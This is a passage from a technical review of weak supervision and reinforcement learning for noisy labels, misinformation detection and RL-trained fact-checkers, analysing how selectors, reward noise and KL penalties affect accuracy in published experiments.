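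Smaller bags would share the credit among fewer decisions, but they would also change accuracy less. With 488 validation articles, accuracy can only move in steps of 0.2 percentage points, so the reward for many small bags would be exactly zero.

The baseline can also be a problem. If almost any bag of recent articles improves the detector, nearly every reward is positive, and the updates strengthen whatever choices the selector made. Subtracting the average reward of recent bags would correct this.

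Qin and colleagues narrowed the credit in another way, by comparing the sentences removed in two successive epochs and ignoring those removed in both. If F1 rose, the update encouraged the removals made only in the later epoch and discouraged those made only in the earlier one. The sentences in each group still share one reward, but the easy cases, which are removed both times, no longer add noise.

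### WeFEND's results

Wang and colleagues had 2,440 labelled articles for training and 1,740 for testing, with half of each set fake, and 22,981 unlabelled articles. The labelled training articles dated from March to September 2018, and the test and unlabelled articles from September and October. The detector in the table is a convolutional neural network (CNN), which looks for short sequences of words that help distinguish fake articles from real ones. Precision is the share of articles flagged as fake that are fake, and recall is the share of fake articles that the detector flags.

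| Training data | Accuracy | Precision (fake) | Recall (fake) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert labels | 0.747 | 0.869 | 0.580 |
| Weak labels | 0.759 | 0.754 | 0.769 |
| Expert labels and all weak labels | 0.807 | 0.846 | 0.751 |
| Expert labels and selected weak labels | 0.824 | 0.880 | 0.751 |

Most of the improvement comes from adding all the weak labels, which raises accuracy by 6.0 percentage points. The selector adds another 1.7. Some of the 6.0 points may be due to more recent data, since the weakly labelled articles come from the same period as the test articles.

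The selector's 1.7-point gain corresponds to about 30 test articles. Recall doesn't change, so the whole gain comes from real articles, of which the detector wrongly flags about 89 instead of 119. That is useful if a false accusation does serious harm, but 30 articles is weak evidence for a conclusion. The standard error of each accuracy is about 0.9 points. If the two detectors' errors were independent, the difference would have a standard error of 1.3 points, and a gain of 1.7 could well be due to chance.

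However, the detectors were tested on the same articles, which makes the comparison more precise. A net gain of 30 correct classifications would be statistically significant at the 5% level if the detectors disagreed on fewer than about 230 articles. Wang and colleagues also trained each version five times, and average accuracy was consistently higher with the selector after the twelfth epoch. This makes a lucky training run a less likely explanation for the gain, but the uncertainty from using only one set of test articles remains.

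The experiment also does not include a simpler filter for comparison. Dropping the weak labels the annotator was least sure about might have given much of the same gain without reinforcement learning.

Later results may not be comparable with these. The dataset that Wang and colleagues released in July 2020 is larger, and 1,482 of its 10,141 test articles are fake. Calling every article real would be 85% accurate on that test set, compared with 50% on the original.

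### Cost and dependence on the validation set

A reward based on validation accuracy takes a lot of computation because each reward requires some training. With 200 bags per epoch and 100 epochs, WeFEND retrains its detector about 20,000 times. This is practical for a small network that reads only headlines, but it would require far too much computation for a large language model.

All those rewards come from the same validation articles. Wang and colleagues set aside a fifth of the labelled training articles, about 488, for validation. The selector can learn to favour selections that suit the quirks of these articles but don't help on other news. A separate test set can reveal this overfitting but doesn't prevent it.

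The validation articles are also older than the articles the selector has to judge. The selector therefore earns rewards for choosing new articles that help classify old ones, and it may discard correct labels on new topics because they don't help with the old articles. A more recent validation set would fit the task better, but experts would have to keep labelling new articles, which is the work the system is meant to reduce.

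Errors in the validation labels cause errors in the reward. WeFEND's experts judged articles by their headlines alone. If they tended to mistake sensational but true headlines for fake ones, a selector that kept weak labels with the same bias would earn more reward.

### Data valuation

Yoon, Arık and Pfister (2019), in *Data Valuation using Reinforcement Learning*, developed a more general selector. It outputs the probability of using each example in training, which also serves as an estimate of the example's value. Unlike WeFEND's selector, it scores each example independently of those already kept, and its input includes the example itself.

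In each round, the method draws a subset from a batch of 2,000 examples, trains the classifier on that subset for 200 steps, and measures the loss on a small validation set. It then subtracts a moving average of recent losses from this loss and uses the difference in a REINFORCE update. Loss is a finer measure than accuracy because it changes even when no prediction switches from wrong to right. The moving average keeps the rewards centred as the classifier improves. All the decisions in a batch still receive the same reward.

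Yoon and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, after giving 40% of the training images random labels. They had 1,000 correctly labelled validation images.

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Train on the 1,000 trusted labels only | 9.9 |
| Train on all the noisy labels | 50.7 |
| Train on the noisy labels, then the trusted ones | 54.5 |
| Reweight examples by their gradients | 61.3 |
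| Data valuation by reinforcement learning | 66.6 |
| Train on the correctly labelled 60% only | 74.6 |

These results are stronger evidence for selection than WeFEND's because they compare selection with a direct alternative use of the trusted labels, which *Weaker Than You Think* found hard to beat on text. Selection was 12 points better, but the label errors were random. In a test with a different network, where all the wrong labels were the same class, selection's lead over reweighting shrank to 1.5 points.

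The method also needed fairly little computing time and validation data. On CIFAR-100, it took less than eight hours on one graphics processor, after less than four hours of ordinary training. On three other datasets, 100 to 400 validation examples were enough to find wrong labels reasonably well.

Other researchers' comparisons are less favourable to reinforcement learning. *OpenDataVal* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) tested eleven ways of valuing data, mainly on small tables of data with randomly reversed labels. Reinforcement learning found wrong labels better than chance, but a simpler method called Data-OOB was clearly best. Data-OOB, which needs no trusted labels, trains many simple models on random samples of the data and checks each example's label against the predictions of the models that didn't train on it. *LossVal* (2024) found that data valuation by reinforcement learning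 performed well, but other methods beat it on every task. Neither comparison is fully independent, since two of the *OpenDataVal* researchers had developed Data-OOB and *LossVal* introduced a competing method.

### Selecting data for language models

Recent work on language models doesn't show that selectors trained by reinforcement learning reliably beat simpler filters. The most direct comparison is *RL-Guided Data Selection for Language Model Finetuning* (Jha, Gupta and Nandi, 2025), which grouped the training texts into 64 clusters and trained selectors to pick clusters until they had 5% of the data. To save time, it used a smaller model to compute the reward, which was the improvement in that model's validation loss as each cluster was added. The table gives the larger model's accuracy in percent on language inference (ANLI), sentiment (GooglePlay), hate speech (MetaHate) and multiple-choice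 questions (MMLU). DQN and PPO are standard reinforcement-learning algorithms.

| Training data | ANLI | GooglePlay | MetaHate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 64.8 | 68.1 | 83.2 | 49.4 |
| Random 5% | 54.2 | 58.3 | 72.6 | 40.9 |
| 5% with the highest loss | 57.4 | 21.9 | 84.0 | 37.3 |
| DQN | 57.6 | 65.6 | 69.4 | 44.3 |
| PPO | 54.2 | 62.3 | 60.9 | 44.8 |
| PPO with a pre-trained value estimate | 56.2 | 60.2 | 88.0 | 44.2 |
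| Search guided by predicted rewards | 53.8 | 68.4 | 94.0 | 41.7 |

On MetaHate, five of the six reinforcement-learning policies that Jha and colleagues tried did worse than a random 5%, which contradicts their claim that all the policies consistently beat random selection and the simple filters. The best policy did beat the simple filters on each dataset, but which policy was best varied. DQN was best on ANLI and GooglePlay, and versions of PPO were best on MetaHate and MMLU, so nobody would know in advance which to use. The results were also unstable, as the 88.0% on MetaHate fell to 73.1% when a larger model supplied the reward.

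Their main result, a gain of 10.8 points over training on all of MetaHate, came from the guided search. It trains a model to predict the reward of whole selections, measures the actual reward of the most promising ones, and updates the predictions. Because it scores whole selections, it doesn't need to train a policy by assigning credit to individual decisions. *AutoData* (2026) uses a similar loop for pre-training data, in which a language model proposes selection programs and receives the validation score of a small model trained on the selected data.

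Other methods give each example its own score. In *Data Agent* (Yang, Su and colleagues, 2026), the selector's reward combines an example's current loss with the classifier's uncertainty about it. Scoring examples individually solves the credit problem, and this reward needs no validation set. The method cut training computation by more than half on ImageNet-1k, a large image dataset, without lowering accuracy. But wrong labels often have a high loss, so the reward can favour them. To handle noisy data, Yang and colleagues added a signal that measures whether an image and its label match in meaning.

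*GradAlign* (Yang, Du and colleagues, 2026) keeps the trusted validation set but replaces trial and error with a calculation. It selects problems for training a language model by reinforcement learning. Trying an update on every problem and measuring the improvement would take too much computation, so GradAlign compares the direction of each problem's policy gradient with the average direction on at most 200 trusted problems. It keeps the closest matches and repeats the comparison as the model changes. This applies the reweighting idea to policy gradients and increases computation by an estimated 65%. GradAlign outperformed the other selection methods tested, including when the rewards were unreliable.

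A score that works well for selecting data may work poorly as a reward for reinforcement learning. *RePro* (2025) tried to train a model to rewrite web text, with each text's measured influence on later training as the reward. The reward didn't improve consistently, probably because the signal was too fine-grained. *DataRater* (2025) trains a filter without reinforcement learning, using feedback from eight small language models. The filter improved results for most model sizes and tasks, but training it took about 58% of the computation needed to train a one-billion-parameter model.

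Random selection is also hard to beat. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (2024) tested filters that use no outside model on two datasets with millions of examples, and nearly all struggled to beat random selection significantly. Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, found the same for filters that choose difficult examples. The less closely a selection matched the range of the full data, the lower the model's accuracy was. These studies show that a selector can do harm by keeping too narrow a range of examples, even if every label it keeps is correct. However, they weren't mainly about wrong labels, which random selection doesn't remove.

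## How well does weak supervision work for misinformation detection?

Weak supervision can help a misinformation detector keep up with new topics, but the measured gains are usually a few percentage points, often on small test sets. It works best alongside some recent trusted labels. Since 2025, much of the research has moved to language models that search for evidence and judge claims. Researchers have trained several of these by reinforcement learning, usually with fact-checkers' verdicts as part of the reward.

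### Why labels are scarce and age quickly

Professional fact-checking produces few labels. Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues (2026), in *VeriTaS*, found about 398,000 fact-checks worldwide in a standard online format, dating from 2016 to March 2026, or roughly 106 a day across all languages.

The labels also become less useful as the news changes. Wang and colleagues trained a detector on the text of WeChat articles from March to September 2018. It was about 90% accurate on other articles from the same months but only about 70% on articles from September and October. A model that used only readers' reports performed about equally well on both sets. Features extracted from the reports overlapped between the two periods, while features extracted from the articles formed separate clusters.

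The 20-point drop may overstate how quickly labels become outdated. A random split of articles from the same months can put one article about a story in the training set and another in the test set, so a detector can score well by recognising the story. The test of the reports also covered only eight months. Still, that test explains why WeFEND's annotator can learn from old reports and label new articles.

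### Weak signals and their typical errors

| Signal | What it records | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Reader reports | A reader's suspicion | Readers report true articles they dislike |
| Comments | Readers' reactions | True stories can also divide readers, and people can plant comments |
| Sharing patterns | Who spreads an article | Partisan users also share true news |
| Source reputation | The publisher's record | True articles from a poor source count as fake |
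| Matches to fact-checks | Similarity to a checked claim | A small change in wording can change the verdict, and new claims have no match |
| Language-model verdicts | A model's knowledge or search results | The model relies on old facts or calls true claims false |

Most of these errors are systematic. In Community Notes, for example, volunteers on the social network X write and rate notes that correct misleading posts. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites evidence that these volunteers disproportionately flag and rate content they disagree with.

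### Weak social supervision

*Detecting Fake News with Weak Social Supervision* (2019) uses the term weak social supervision for training signals taken from users, their posts and their networks. Shu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Multi-Source Weak Social Supervision for Early Detection of Fake News*, turned the idea into three rules about the users who share an article. Each rule labels the article as fake under one condition:

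- **Sentiment:** the users' sentiment about the article varies widely.
- **Bias:** the users are strongly partisan on average.
- **Credibility:** the users tend to belong to large clusters of similar accounts, which may be coordinating.

Shu and colleagues tuned the thresholds on labelled articles from GossipCop, a site that checks celebrity news. The three rules were right on 59%, 74% and 74% of these articles, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers then applied the same thresholds to political news, with trusted labels from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The sentiment rule labelled 29% of the celebrity articles as fake but 75% of the political ones, perhaps because political news divides readers even when it is true.

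Shu and colleagues combined the rules with trusted labels using a form of learned reweighting, in which a second network gives each weak label a weight between 0 and 1. The detector also has a separate output layer for each rule, so it can learn how that rule labels articles without treating the labels as correct. Once trained, the detector needs only an article's text, so it can classify the article before anyone shares it. The table gives the accuracy of a detector built on RoBERTa, a pre-trained language model.

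| Training data | GossipCop | PolitiFact |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted labels only | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Weak labels only | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Both, treated alike | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Both, with weak labels combined by Snorkel | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Both, with learned weights and separate layers | 0.80 | 0.82 |

On GossipCop, simply adding the weak labels gave nearly all of the gain. On PolitiFact, adding them carelessly hurt performance. The full method raised accuracy there by five percentage points, but that is only about three articles, because the test set had about 61.

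The learned weights also did little to separate good labels from bad ones. They averaged 0.85 for the sentiment rule and 0.87 for the trusted labels, although the sentiment rule was wrong on 41% of the articles used to tune it. The separate output layers may explain as much of the gain as the weights do, since they raised the accuracy of another weighting method by two or three points.

### Adapting a detector to a new domain

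A detector trained on celebrity news may learn words and sharing habits that don't carry over to politics. Mosallanezhad, Karami and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Adaptive Fake News Detection via Reinforcement Learning*, used reinforcement learning to remove such clues. Their system turns an article's text, comments and user interactions into a list of numbers. A policy then makes 20 small edits, each of which adds 0.01 to one number or subtracts 0.01 from it. Two fixed classifiers supply the reward after each edit:

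reward = 0.5 × P(correct fake-or-real label) − 0.5 × P(correct domain)

Suppose the first classifier assigns a probability of 0.8 to the correct label and the second assigns 0.9 to the correct domain, so the reward is −0.05. If the edits lower the second probability to 0.5 and leave the first unchanged, the reward rises to +0.15. The policy therefore learns to hide whether an article is about politics or celebrities while keeping the clues to whether it is fake.

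Mosallanezhad and colleagues used 5,415 articles from PolitiFact and 5,819 from GossipCop. The table gives F1 scores.

| Training data | Tested on PolitiFact | Tested on GossipCop |
|---|---|---|
| Same domain | 0.844 | 0.905 |
| Other domain only | 0.726 | 0.601 |
| Other domain plus 30% of the target domain's training labels | 0.892 | 0.815 |
| Best competing method with the same labels | 0.876 | 0.795 |

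Most of the improvement came from the added labels, which raised the best competing method's score from 0.704 to 0.876 on PolitiFact. Reinforcement learning beat that method by only 0.016 on PolitiFact and 0.020 on GossipCop, less than the reported margins of error of 0.03 and 0.04.

The added labels also amount to about 1,500 checked articles in the new domain, which nobody has when a story breaks. Weak labels might replace them, as Mosallanezhad and colleagues suggest for future work. They also warn that malicious comments promoting a fake article could mislead their detector.

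### Fact-checkers trained by reinforcement learning

Language models can help with labelling without judging the claims themselves. Rothermel and colleagues had four models read published fact-checks and convert the verdicts to a common scale. On 204 claims, the resulting labels matched human annotators' choice between acceptable, misleading and uncertain 97.5% of the time. This task is easier than fact-checking because the published fact-checks already contain the verdicts.

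Judging a new claim usually requires searching for evidence. *Veri-R1* (2025), *FactGuard* (2026), *DeLIVeR* (2026) and *MM-VeriAgent* (2026) use GRPO to train language models for parts of this work. *From Verdict to Process* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) also uses GRPO in ProFact, a system designed to write questions about a claim, search for answers and give a verdict.

| System | What the policy learns to do | What earns reward |
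|---|---|---|
| *Veri-R1* | Search and judge claims | The final answer |
| *FactGuard* | Judge videos with the help of tools | A correct verdict and good tool use, with unequal costs for different errors |
| *DeLIVeR* | Write questions that guide a search | Format, structure and accuracy |
| *MM-VeriAgent* | Check multimodal claims with tools | Correct verdict and source labels, matching evidence and a readable format |
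| ProFact | Write questions, search and judge | A correct verdict and overlap with human-written questions and answers |

A correct verdict is a weak signal that a policy researched the claim well, because the policy can guess correctly after a poor search. Yang and colleagues tested this by training ProFact with and without the rewards for questions and answers. They used AVeriTeC, a set of real claims with verdicts and evidence from human annotators. HerO, an earlier system, writes imaginary fact-checking articles to guide its search. The table gives accuracy in percent.

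| Language model | HerO | ProFact, verdict reward only | ProFact, all rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61.0 | 64.6 | 68.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.8 | 62.8 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 68.2 | 66.0 | 69.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.2 | 64.2 | 70.3 |

With only the verdict reward, ProFact did worse than HerO on three of the four models. The extra rewards added between 3.6 and 7.4 points. These rewards are also imperfect because they measure shared wording and can give little credit to a good question that no annotator asked. But verdict accuracy doesn't depend on wording, so its rise suggests that the policy also learned to find better evidence.

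### Events after the training data

ProFact's results provide little evidence of how well it works on new events. He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* that the newest claim in the AVeriTeC test data dates from October 2020. Current language models may have seen many of these claims and their verdicts during training.

Rothermel and colleagues add new claims to their benchmark every quarter. They score each claim from −1 (misleading) to +1 (acceptable) and measure the models' squared error. Without web search, the average error rose from about 0.6 on claims from before the models' knowledge cutoffs to more than 0.8 on later claims. Search greatly helped the best models. On claims from early 2026, it raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 62.2% to 89.6% accuracy and Gemini 3 Flash from 81.4% to 90.5%, even though the test excluded sources published after each claim.

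Many models were biased toward rating claims as misleading. Without search, Gemini 3.1 Pro had an average squared error of 1.21 on acceptable claims and 0.05 on misleading ones. A detector trained on such a model's labels would learn the same bias.

He et al. found that 17% to 29% of claims from late 2025, depending on the model, were probably answerable from older knowledge. For example, a model can reject the claim that Barron Trump had announced a run for the Senate in 2028 from his birth year and the minimum age for senators. The models were 5 to 11 points less accurate on the other claims, although the difference was not statistically significant for two of the six models.

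They then tested the models on 154 claims that none of them could easily answer from memory. No model reached 56% on macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for each verdict, so rare verdicts count as much as common ones. These results are much worse than those on Rothermel and colleagues' benchmark, but the task was harder. About a fifth of the claims had the verdict "not enough evidence". The models also ran inside a fact-checking program called DEFAME. In Rothermel and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.6 was less accurate with DEFAME than with ordinary search.

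The 154 claims also show a danger in rewarding only the verdict. Fact-checkers had refuted 68% of them, so always answering "refuted" would be more accurate than the best of the six models, which was right 64% of the time, but would have a macro-F1 of only about 27%. A policy that settled on this answer would stop learning under GRPO, because all its answers to a claim would earn the same reward.

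### Articles that nobody reports

In the WeChat study, experts checked only articles that readers had reported. Even the "real" articles had made someone suspicious, so the results don't show how the detector would classify ordinary news. Denoising doesn't help because it can only correct labels for articles already in the sample. It would help to have experts check a random sample of unreported articles.

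The share of fake articles also affects how many of a detector's warnings are correct. On a test set where half the articles were fake, WeFEND flagged 75.1% of the fake articles and 10.2% of the real ones. If these rates held in a feed of 10,000 articles where 5% were fake, the detector would flag about 376 fake articles and 969 real ones, so only 28% of its warnings would be correct.

Fact-checks have a similar gap, because fact-checkers mostly choose claims that look false. Rothermel and colleagues found that only about 0.3% of fact-checks concerned fully acceptable claims. They balanced their benchmark by having language models correct misleading claims, but some of the corrected claims sound unnatural, so a detector might learn to recognise their style.

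### Coordinated reporting

Users can also coordinate their reports. *Cleaning Up the Streets* (2023) cites a case on the Chinese social network Weibo, where fans of celebrities publicly organised mass reports of critical posts. Methods that treat agreement as a sign of accuracy, such as Dawid–Skene, can wrongly rate such a group as reliable.

Expert checks can expose hostile users. *Fake News Detection in Social Networks via Crowd Signals* (Tschiatschek, Singla and colleagues, 2017) introduces Detective, an algorithm that estimates how often each user flags fake articles and how often they flag real ones. It regularly sends a few articles to experts and updates its estimates from their verdicts. A user who is always wrong (J = −1) becomes as useful as an expert, because the algorithm can reverse that user's reports. In experiments with data from Facebook, Detective worked even when most users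 were hostile, while methods that ignored differences in accuracy failed.

However, Detective needs a history for each user, and Wang and colleagues note that participation is too uneven to estimate many users' reliability well. An attacker could also report honestly for months and then lie about one target.

Community Notes tries to separate helpfulness from political agreement without expert labels. It models each rating as

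rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's leaning × note's leaning)

Under the basic rule, a note appears if its estimated helpfulness is above 0.4 and its leaning is between −0.5 and 0.5. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's code on simulated ratings in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*. The system withheld only 1.3% of helpful notes when every rater rated every note, but more than 40% when ratings were as sparse as they are on X, even with honest raters. When about 12% of raters consistently marked down helpful notes, it withheld all the helpful notes. A filter removes raters who often disagree with the system's decisions, but a group that large changes those decisions. X has since changed its scoring, so the exact threshold may be different now.

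These ratings could also be used as a reward. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposes training language models to write notes that a reward model predicts users with different views will find helpful. But a reward based on whether notes earn "helpful" status would partly measure how quickly they were submitted. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), 13% of a language model's notes earned that status, and 85% of human writers had a lower rate. The model submitted its notes later than people did, so its notes received fewer ratings, which the scoring penalises.

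### Publisher-level labels

Labelling every article by its publisher's reputation takes little effort, but it can teach a detector to recognise publishers instead of false claims. Suppose two publishers each contribute 1,000 articles, and 40% of the first's are false compared with 2% of the second's. A detector that learns to tell their styles apart will match the publisher-level labels perfectly, but it will be right about only 400 of the first publisher's articles and 980 of the second's, or 69% overall.

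Filters based on loss or a classifier's confidence won't find these errors, as with the newspaper that readers always report. Trusted labels help only if they cover both true and false articles from the same publisher. Testing on publishers absent from the training data can show whether the detector has learned anything more general.

### What counts as fake

Some labels are uncertain because people mean different things by "fake". Wang and colleagues define fake news as intentionally fabricated and verifiably false, but their experts read only headlines, which seldom reveal intent. Fact-checkers use ratings such as "half true" and "three Pinocchios", which are hard to convert into a label of fake or real. Mosallanezhad and colleagues left the middle ratings out of part of their PolitiFact data, which probably made the task easier.

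Denoising can estimate which label most annotators would choose, but it can't determine what the label should mean. Asking narrower questions is more useful. Rothermel and colleagues ask separately whether an image or video is authentic, whether it appears in the right context, whether the claim is true and whether it leaves out something important. A true but misleading claim then gets a different label from an invented one. People still disagree about degree. On a seven-point scale, their benchmark's labels matched the human annotators' only 69% of the time.

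## How much random error in the reward can learning survive?

In theory, a policy can learn despite any amount of random error in the reward, as long as correct answers earn rewards more often than incorrect ones. In experiments, language models have often improved even with 30% of their rewards reversed, but most ended up less accurate than with error-free rewards, and a few did far worse.

### How errors shrink the learning signal

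When errors are random, subtracting the group's mean reward leaves the true signal shrunk by the factor J, as shown earlier. If a policy answers a prompt incorrectly with probability p, the average rewards after this subtraction are

correct answer: +Jp

incorrect answer: −J(1 − p)

With ρ+ = 0.2, ρ− = 0.1 and p = 0.5, they are +0.35 and −0.35 instead of +0.5 and −0.5.

GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is

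σ(p) = √(q(1 − q)), where q = 1 − ρ− − Jp

Here q is the share of all answers that receive a reward. After the division, the average advantages of correct and incorrect answers differ by J/σ(p).

Rad and colleagues use this difference to work out how p changes during training. They describe the policy by its log-odds of answering incorrectly, z = log(p/(1 − p)). An incorrect answer comes up with probability p and moves z by (1 − p) times its advantage. A correct answer comes up with probability 1 − p and moves z by −p times its advantage. Adding the two gives an average change in z of −p(1 − p)J/σ(p). Converting log-odds back to a probability multiplies this by p(1 − p) again, so

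dp/dt = −ηJp²(1 − p)²/σ(p)

where η is the step size and t is training time. The equation describes a single prompt and assumes large groups and many small updates.

### Three regimes

Everything on the right-hand side except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction of learning:

- **J above 0:** p falls towards 0, and the policy learns to answer correctly.
- **J equal to 0:** p has no tendency to rise or fall, and only chance moves it.
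- **J below 0:** p rises towards 1, and training ruins the policy.

Rad and colleagues conclude that random errors change the rate of learning but not its outcome, as long as J is positive and the policy answers correctly at least occasionally at the start.

The researchers tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to write Python code. They used 10,239 training problems, groups of eight answers and no KL penalty. They graded each program with unit tests, then reversed some of the verdicts at random. The table gives the average accuracy over five runs on 594 other problems after 1,410 updates. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of these problems.

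| J | ρ+ | ρ− | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6 |
| 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4 |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The direction of change matches the theory in every row, but accuracy at J = −0.1 fell much faster than the equation predicts. At the starting accuracy, such a verifier should change the policy only about 7% as strongly as a perfect one, yet accuracy fell by 12.6 points, while perfect rewards raised it by 8. Rad and colleagues suggest that longer answers may have contributed, since answers that ran past the length limit automatically got no reward. That would add false negatives and lower J further.

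The runs with errors were still behind when training stopped, so the experiment also doesn't show whether they would eventually catch up. The errors may have slowed learning or lowered the accuracy they could eventually reach.

### How much slower learning becomes

Dividing the speed with errors by the speed with a perfect verifier gives

relative speed = J × √(p(1 − p)) / σ(p)

When ρ+ = 0.2, ρ− = 0.1 and p = 0.5, σ(p) is 0.497, so the relative speed is 0.7 × 0.5 / 0.497, or about 70%. Rad and colleagues give a similar rule of thumb that a verifier with J = 0.5 needs about twice as many steps.

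This rule holds only when correct and incorrect answers are about equally common. With the same error rates, the relative speed is 56% when one answer in ten is wrong and 23% when one in a hundred is wrong. The next table gives the training time, in units of 1/η, that the equation predicts for a policy that starts at p = 0.5.

| Target share of wrong answers | Perfect verifier | ρ+ = 0.2, ρ− = 0.1 | Ratio |
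|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3 | 8.2 | 1.5 |
| 1% | 19.7 | 51.9 | 2.6 |
| 0.1% | 63 | 443 | 7.0 |

False negatives cause this late slowdown. When nearly all answers are correct, a perfect verifier gives nearly all of them the same reward, so the standard deviation of the rewards is tiny. Dividing by it gives the rare wrong answer a large negative advantage. If the verifier rejects a fraction ρ− of correct answers, the standard deviation stays at or above roughly √(ρ−(1 − ρ−)), and the wrong answer no longer gets such a large negative advantage.

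Without false negatives, σ(p) shrinks in proportion to √p, so dp/dt is proportional to −p^(3/2) and p eventually falls as 1/t². With false negatives, σ(p) approaches a constant, so dp/dt is proportional to −p² and p eventually falls only as 1/t. Reducing the remaining errors tenfold therefore multiplies the total training time by about 10 with false negatives and by about 3.2 without them. Training may end long before the two policies reach the same accuracy.

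### Why a KL penalty lowers the final accuracy

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Noise-corrected GRPO*. They prove that, under a KL penalty, training with random errors settles at a strictly lower accuracy than training without them, however long it continues.

Their model assumes that each round of training finds the best possible trade-off between reward and penalty. Let s be the probability of a correct answer, so s = 1 − p. Training settles where

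s/(1 − s) = s₀/(1 − s₀) × exp(J/(βσ))

where s₀ is the starting model's probability of a correct answer, β is the size of the penalty and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards at the final accuracy. For a perfect verifier, J is 1 and σ is √(s(1 − s)). Random errors reduce J and add variation of their own to the rewards, so J/σ is always smaller at the same accuracy and the policy settles at a lower s.

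For example, suppose the starting model is right 20% of the time and β = 1. With a perfect verifier, training settles at about 68% accuracy. With ρ+ = 0.2 and ρ− = 0.1, it settles at about 51%, still far above the starting point. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that the final accuracy is always higher than the starting accuracy when J is positive.

The two results are compatible because one describes training without a KL penalty and the other describes training with one. Without the penalty, nothing opposes the reward, so even a weak push towards correct answers eventually gets the policy there. The penalty pulls the policy back towards the starting model. Verifier errors weaken the push but not this pull, so the two balance closer to the starting model. Rad and colleagues find the same effect when they add a KL penalty to their own equation, where p settles between 0 and its starting value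 and approaches 0 as the penalty shrinks.

The loss that the theorem predicts can be very small. El Mansouri and colleagues used β = 0.01 in their experiments, and σ can't exceed 0.5, so the exponent J/(βσ) is at least 200J. Even with J = 0.1, the odds of a correct answer would rise by a factor of at least e²⁰, or about 485 million, so the predicted accuracy is almost 100% with or without errors. The large losses in their experiments must therefore have other causes.

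### Experiments with reversed rewards

El Mansouri and colleagues trained small models for ten passes through the data, with five answers per prompt. They used Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so random errors scale its average update by exactly J. GSM8K contains school-level word problems, and MATH contains competition problems. The table gives final accuracy in percent.

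| Model | Test | No errors | ρ+ = 0.1, ρ− = 0.2 | ρ+ = 0.3, ρ− = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | GSM8K | 74.3 | 69.4 | 62.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GSM8K | 65.7 | 59.8 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | MATH | 48.9 | 39.7 | 34.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MATH | 52.8 | 51.0 | 52.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | MATH | 52.2 | 39.5 | 24.9 |

The loss depended heavily on the model. At the higher error rates, Llama-3.2-3B lost only 0.2 points, while Qwen3-4B lost 27. The largest loss was 30.7 points, for Llama-3.2-1B at ρ+ = 0.4 and ρ− = 0.5.

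Part of the loss may have occurred because El Mansouri and colleagues removed clipping, which normally limits how much an answer's probability can affect a single update. In a shorter test on Llama-3.2-1B, restoring standard clipping raised accuracy by 5.7 to 6.8 points at three levels of error. That test had no error-free runs, so it doesn't show whether clipping protects against errors or improves training whether or not the reward contains errors.

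Learning survived much more error in other experiments. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems with PPO and no KL penalty. They added error by reversing the rewards for all four answers to a question at once. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 started at about 5% and peaked at 75.9% with correct rewards. It still reached 72.0% when rewards were reversed for 40% of questions, even though J was only 0.2. Training failed at 50%, where J is 0.

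In the same study, Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B was much less tolerant and collapsed when 30% of rewards were reversed, although J = 0.4 predicts only slower learning. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) attributes such differences between Qwen and Llama models to their earlier training, and reports that extra training on mathematical text made a Llama model respond to reinforcement learning more like a Qwen model. But model family alone is a poor guide to tolerance, since a Llama model was the most tolerant in El Mansouri and colleagues' experiments.

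In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) ran a similar test on code. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 basic Python problems and measured the average share of unit tests it passed on 90 others. With correct rewards, the average was 89.0%. Reversing all the rewards in up to 20% of groups lowered it by less than one percentage point, and reversing them in 30% lowered it by about two. At 40%, it fell sharply. These estimates are imprecise, though. At 20%, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

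The way the errors are grouped also matters. Plesner and colleagues found that, at a 10% error rate, reversing the reward for whole groups of answers lowered two models' best scores by 0.5 and 0.9 points, while reversing individual answers or test results lowered them by 3.0 to 4.6 points. Most of these comparisons used only one or two runs. Lv and colleagues reversed the reward for whole questions because they expected errors in individual answers to have little effect on final performance.

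GRPO's normalisation may explain this. Reversing all the rewards in a group changes the sign of every advantage but not its size. If this happens with probability f, the average update is 1 − 2f times the correct one, or 80% of it when f = 0.1. Reversing rewards individually also creates differences between equally good answers. In a group of eight wrong answers, the correct update is zero, and it remains zero if all the rewards are reversed. But if each reward has a 10% chance of being reversed, there is a 57% chance that at least one wrong answer is rewarded, and the policy then learns from a meaningless difference.

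In all these experiments, researchers added the errors at random. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) disputes the broader claim that RLVR is robust to noise, including wrong answers in the training data.

### Can more computation make up for errors?

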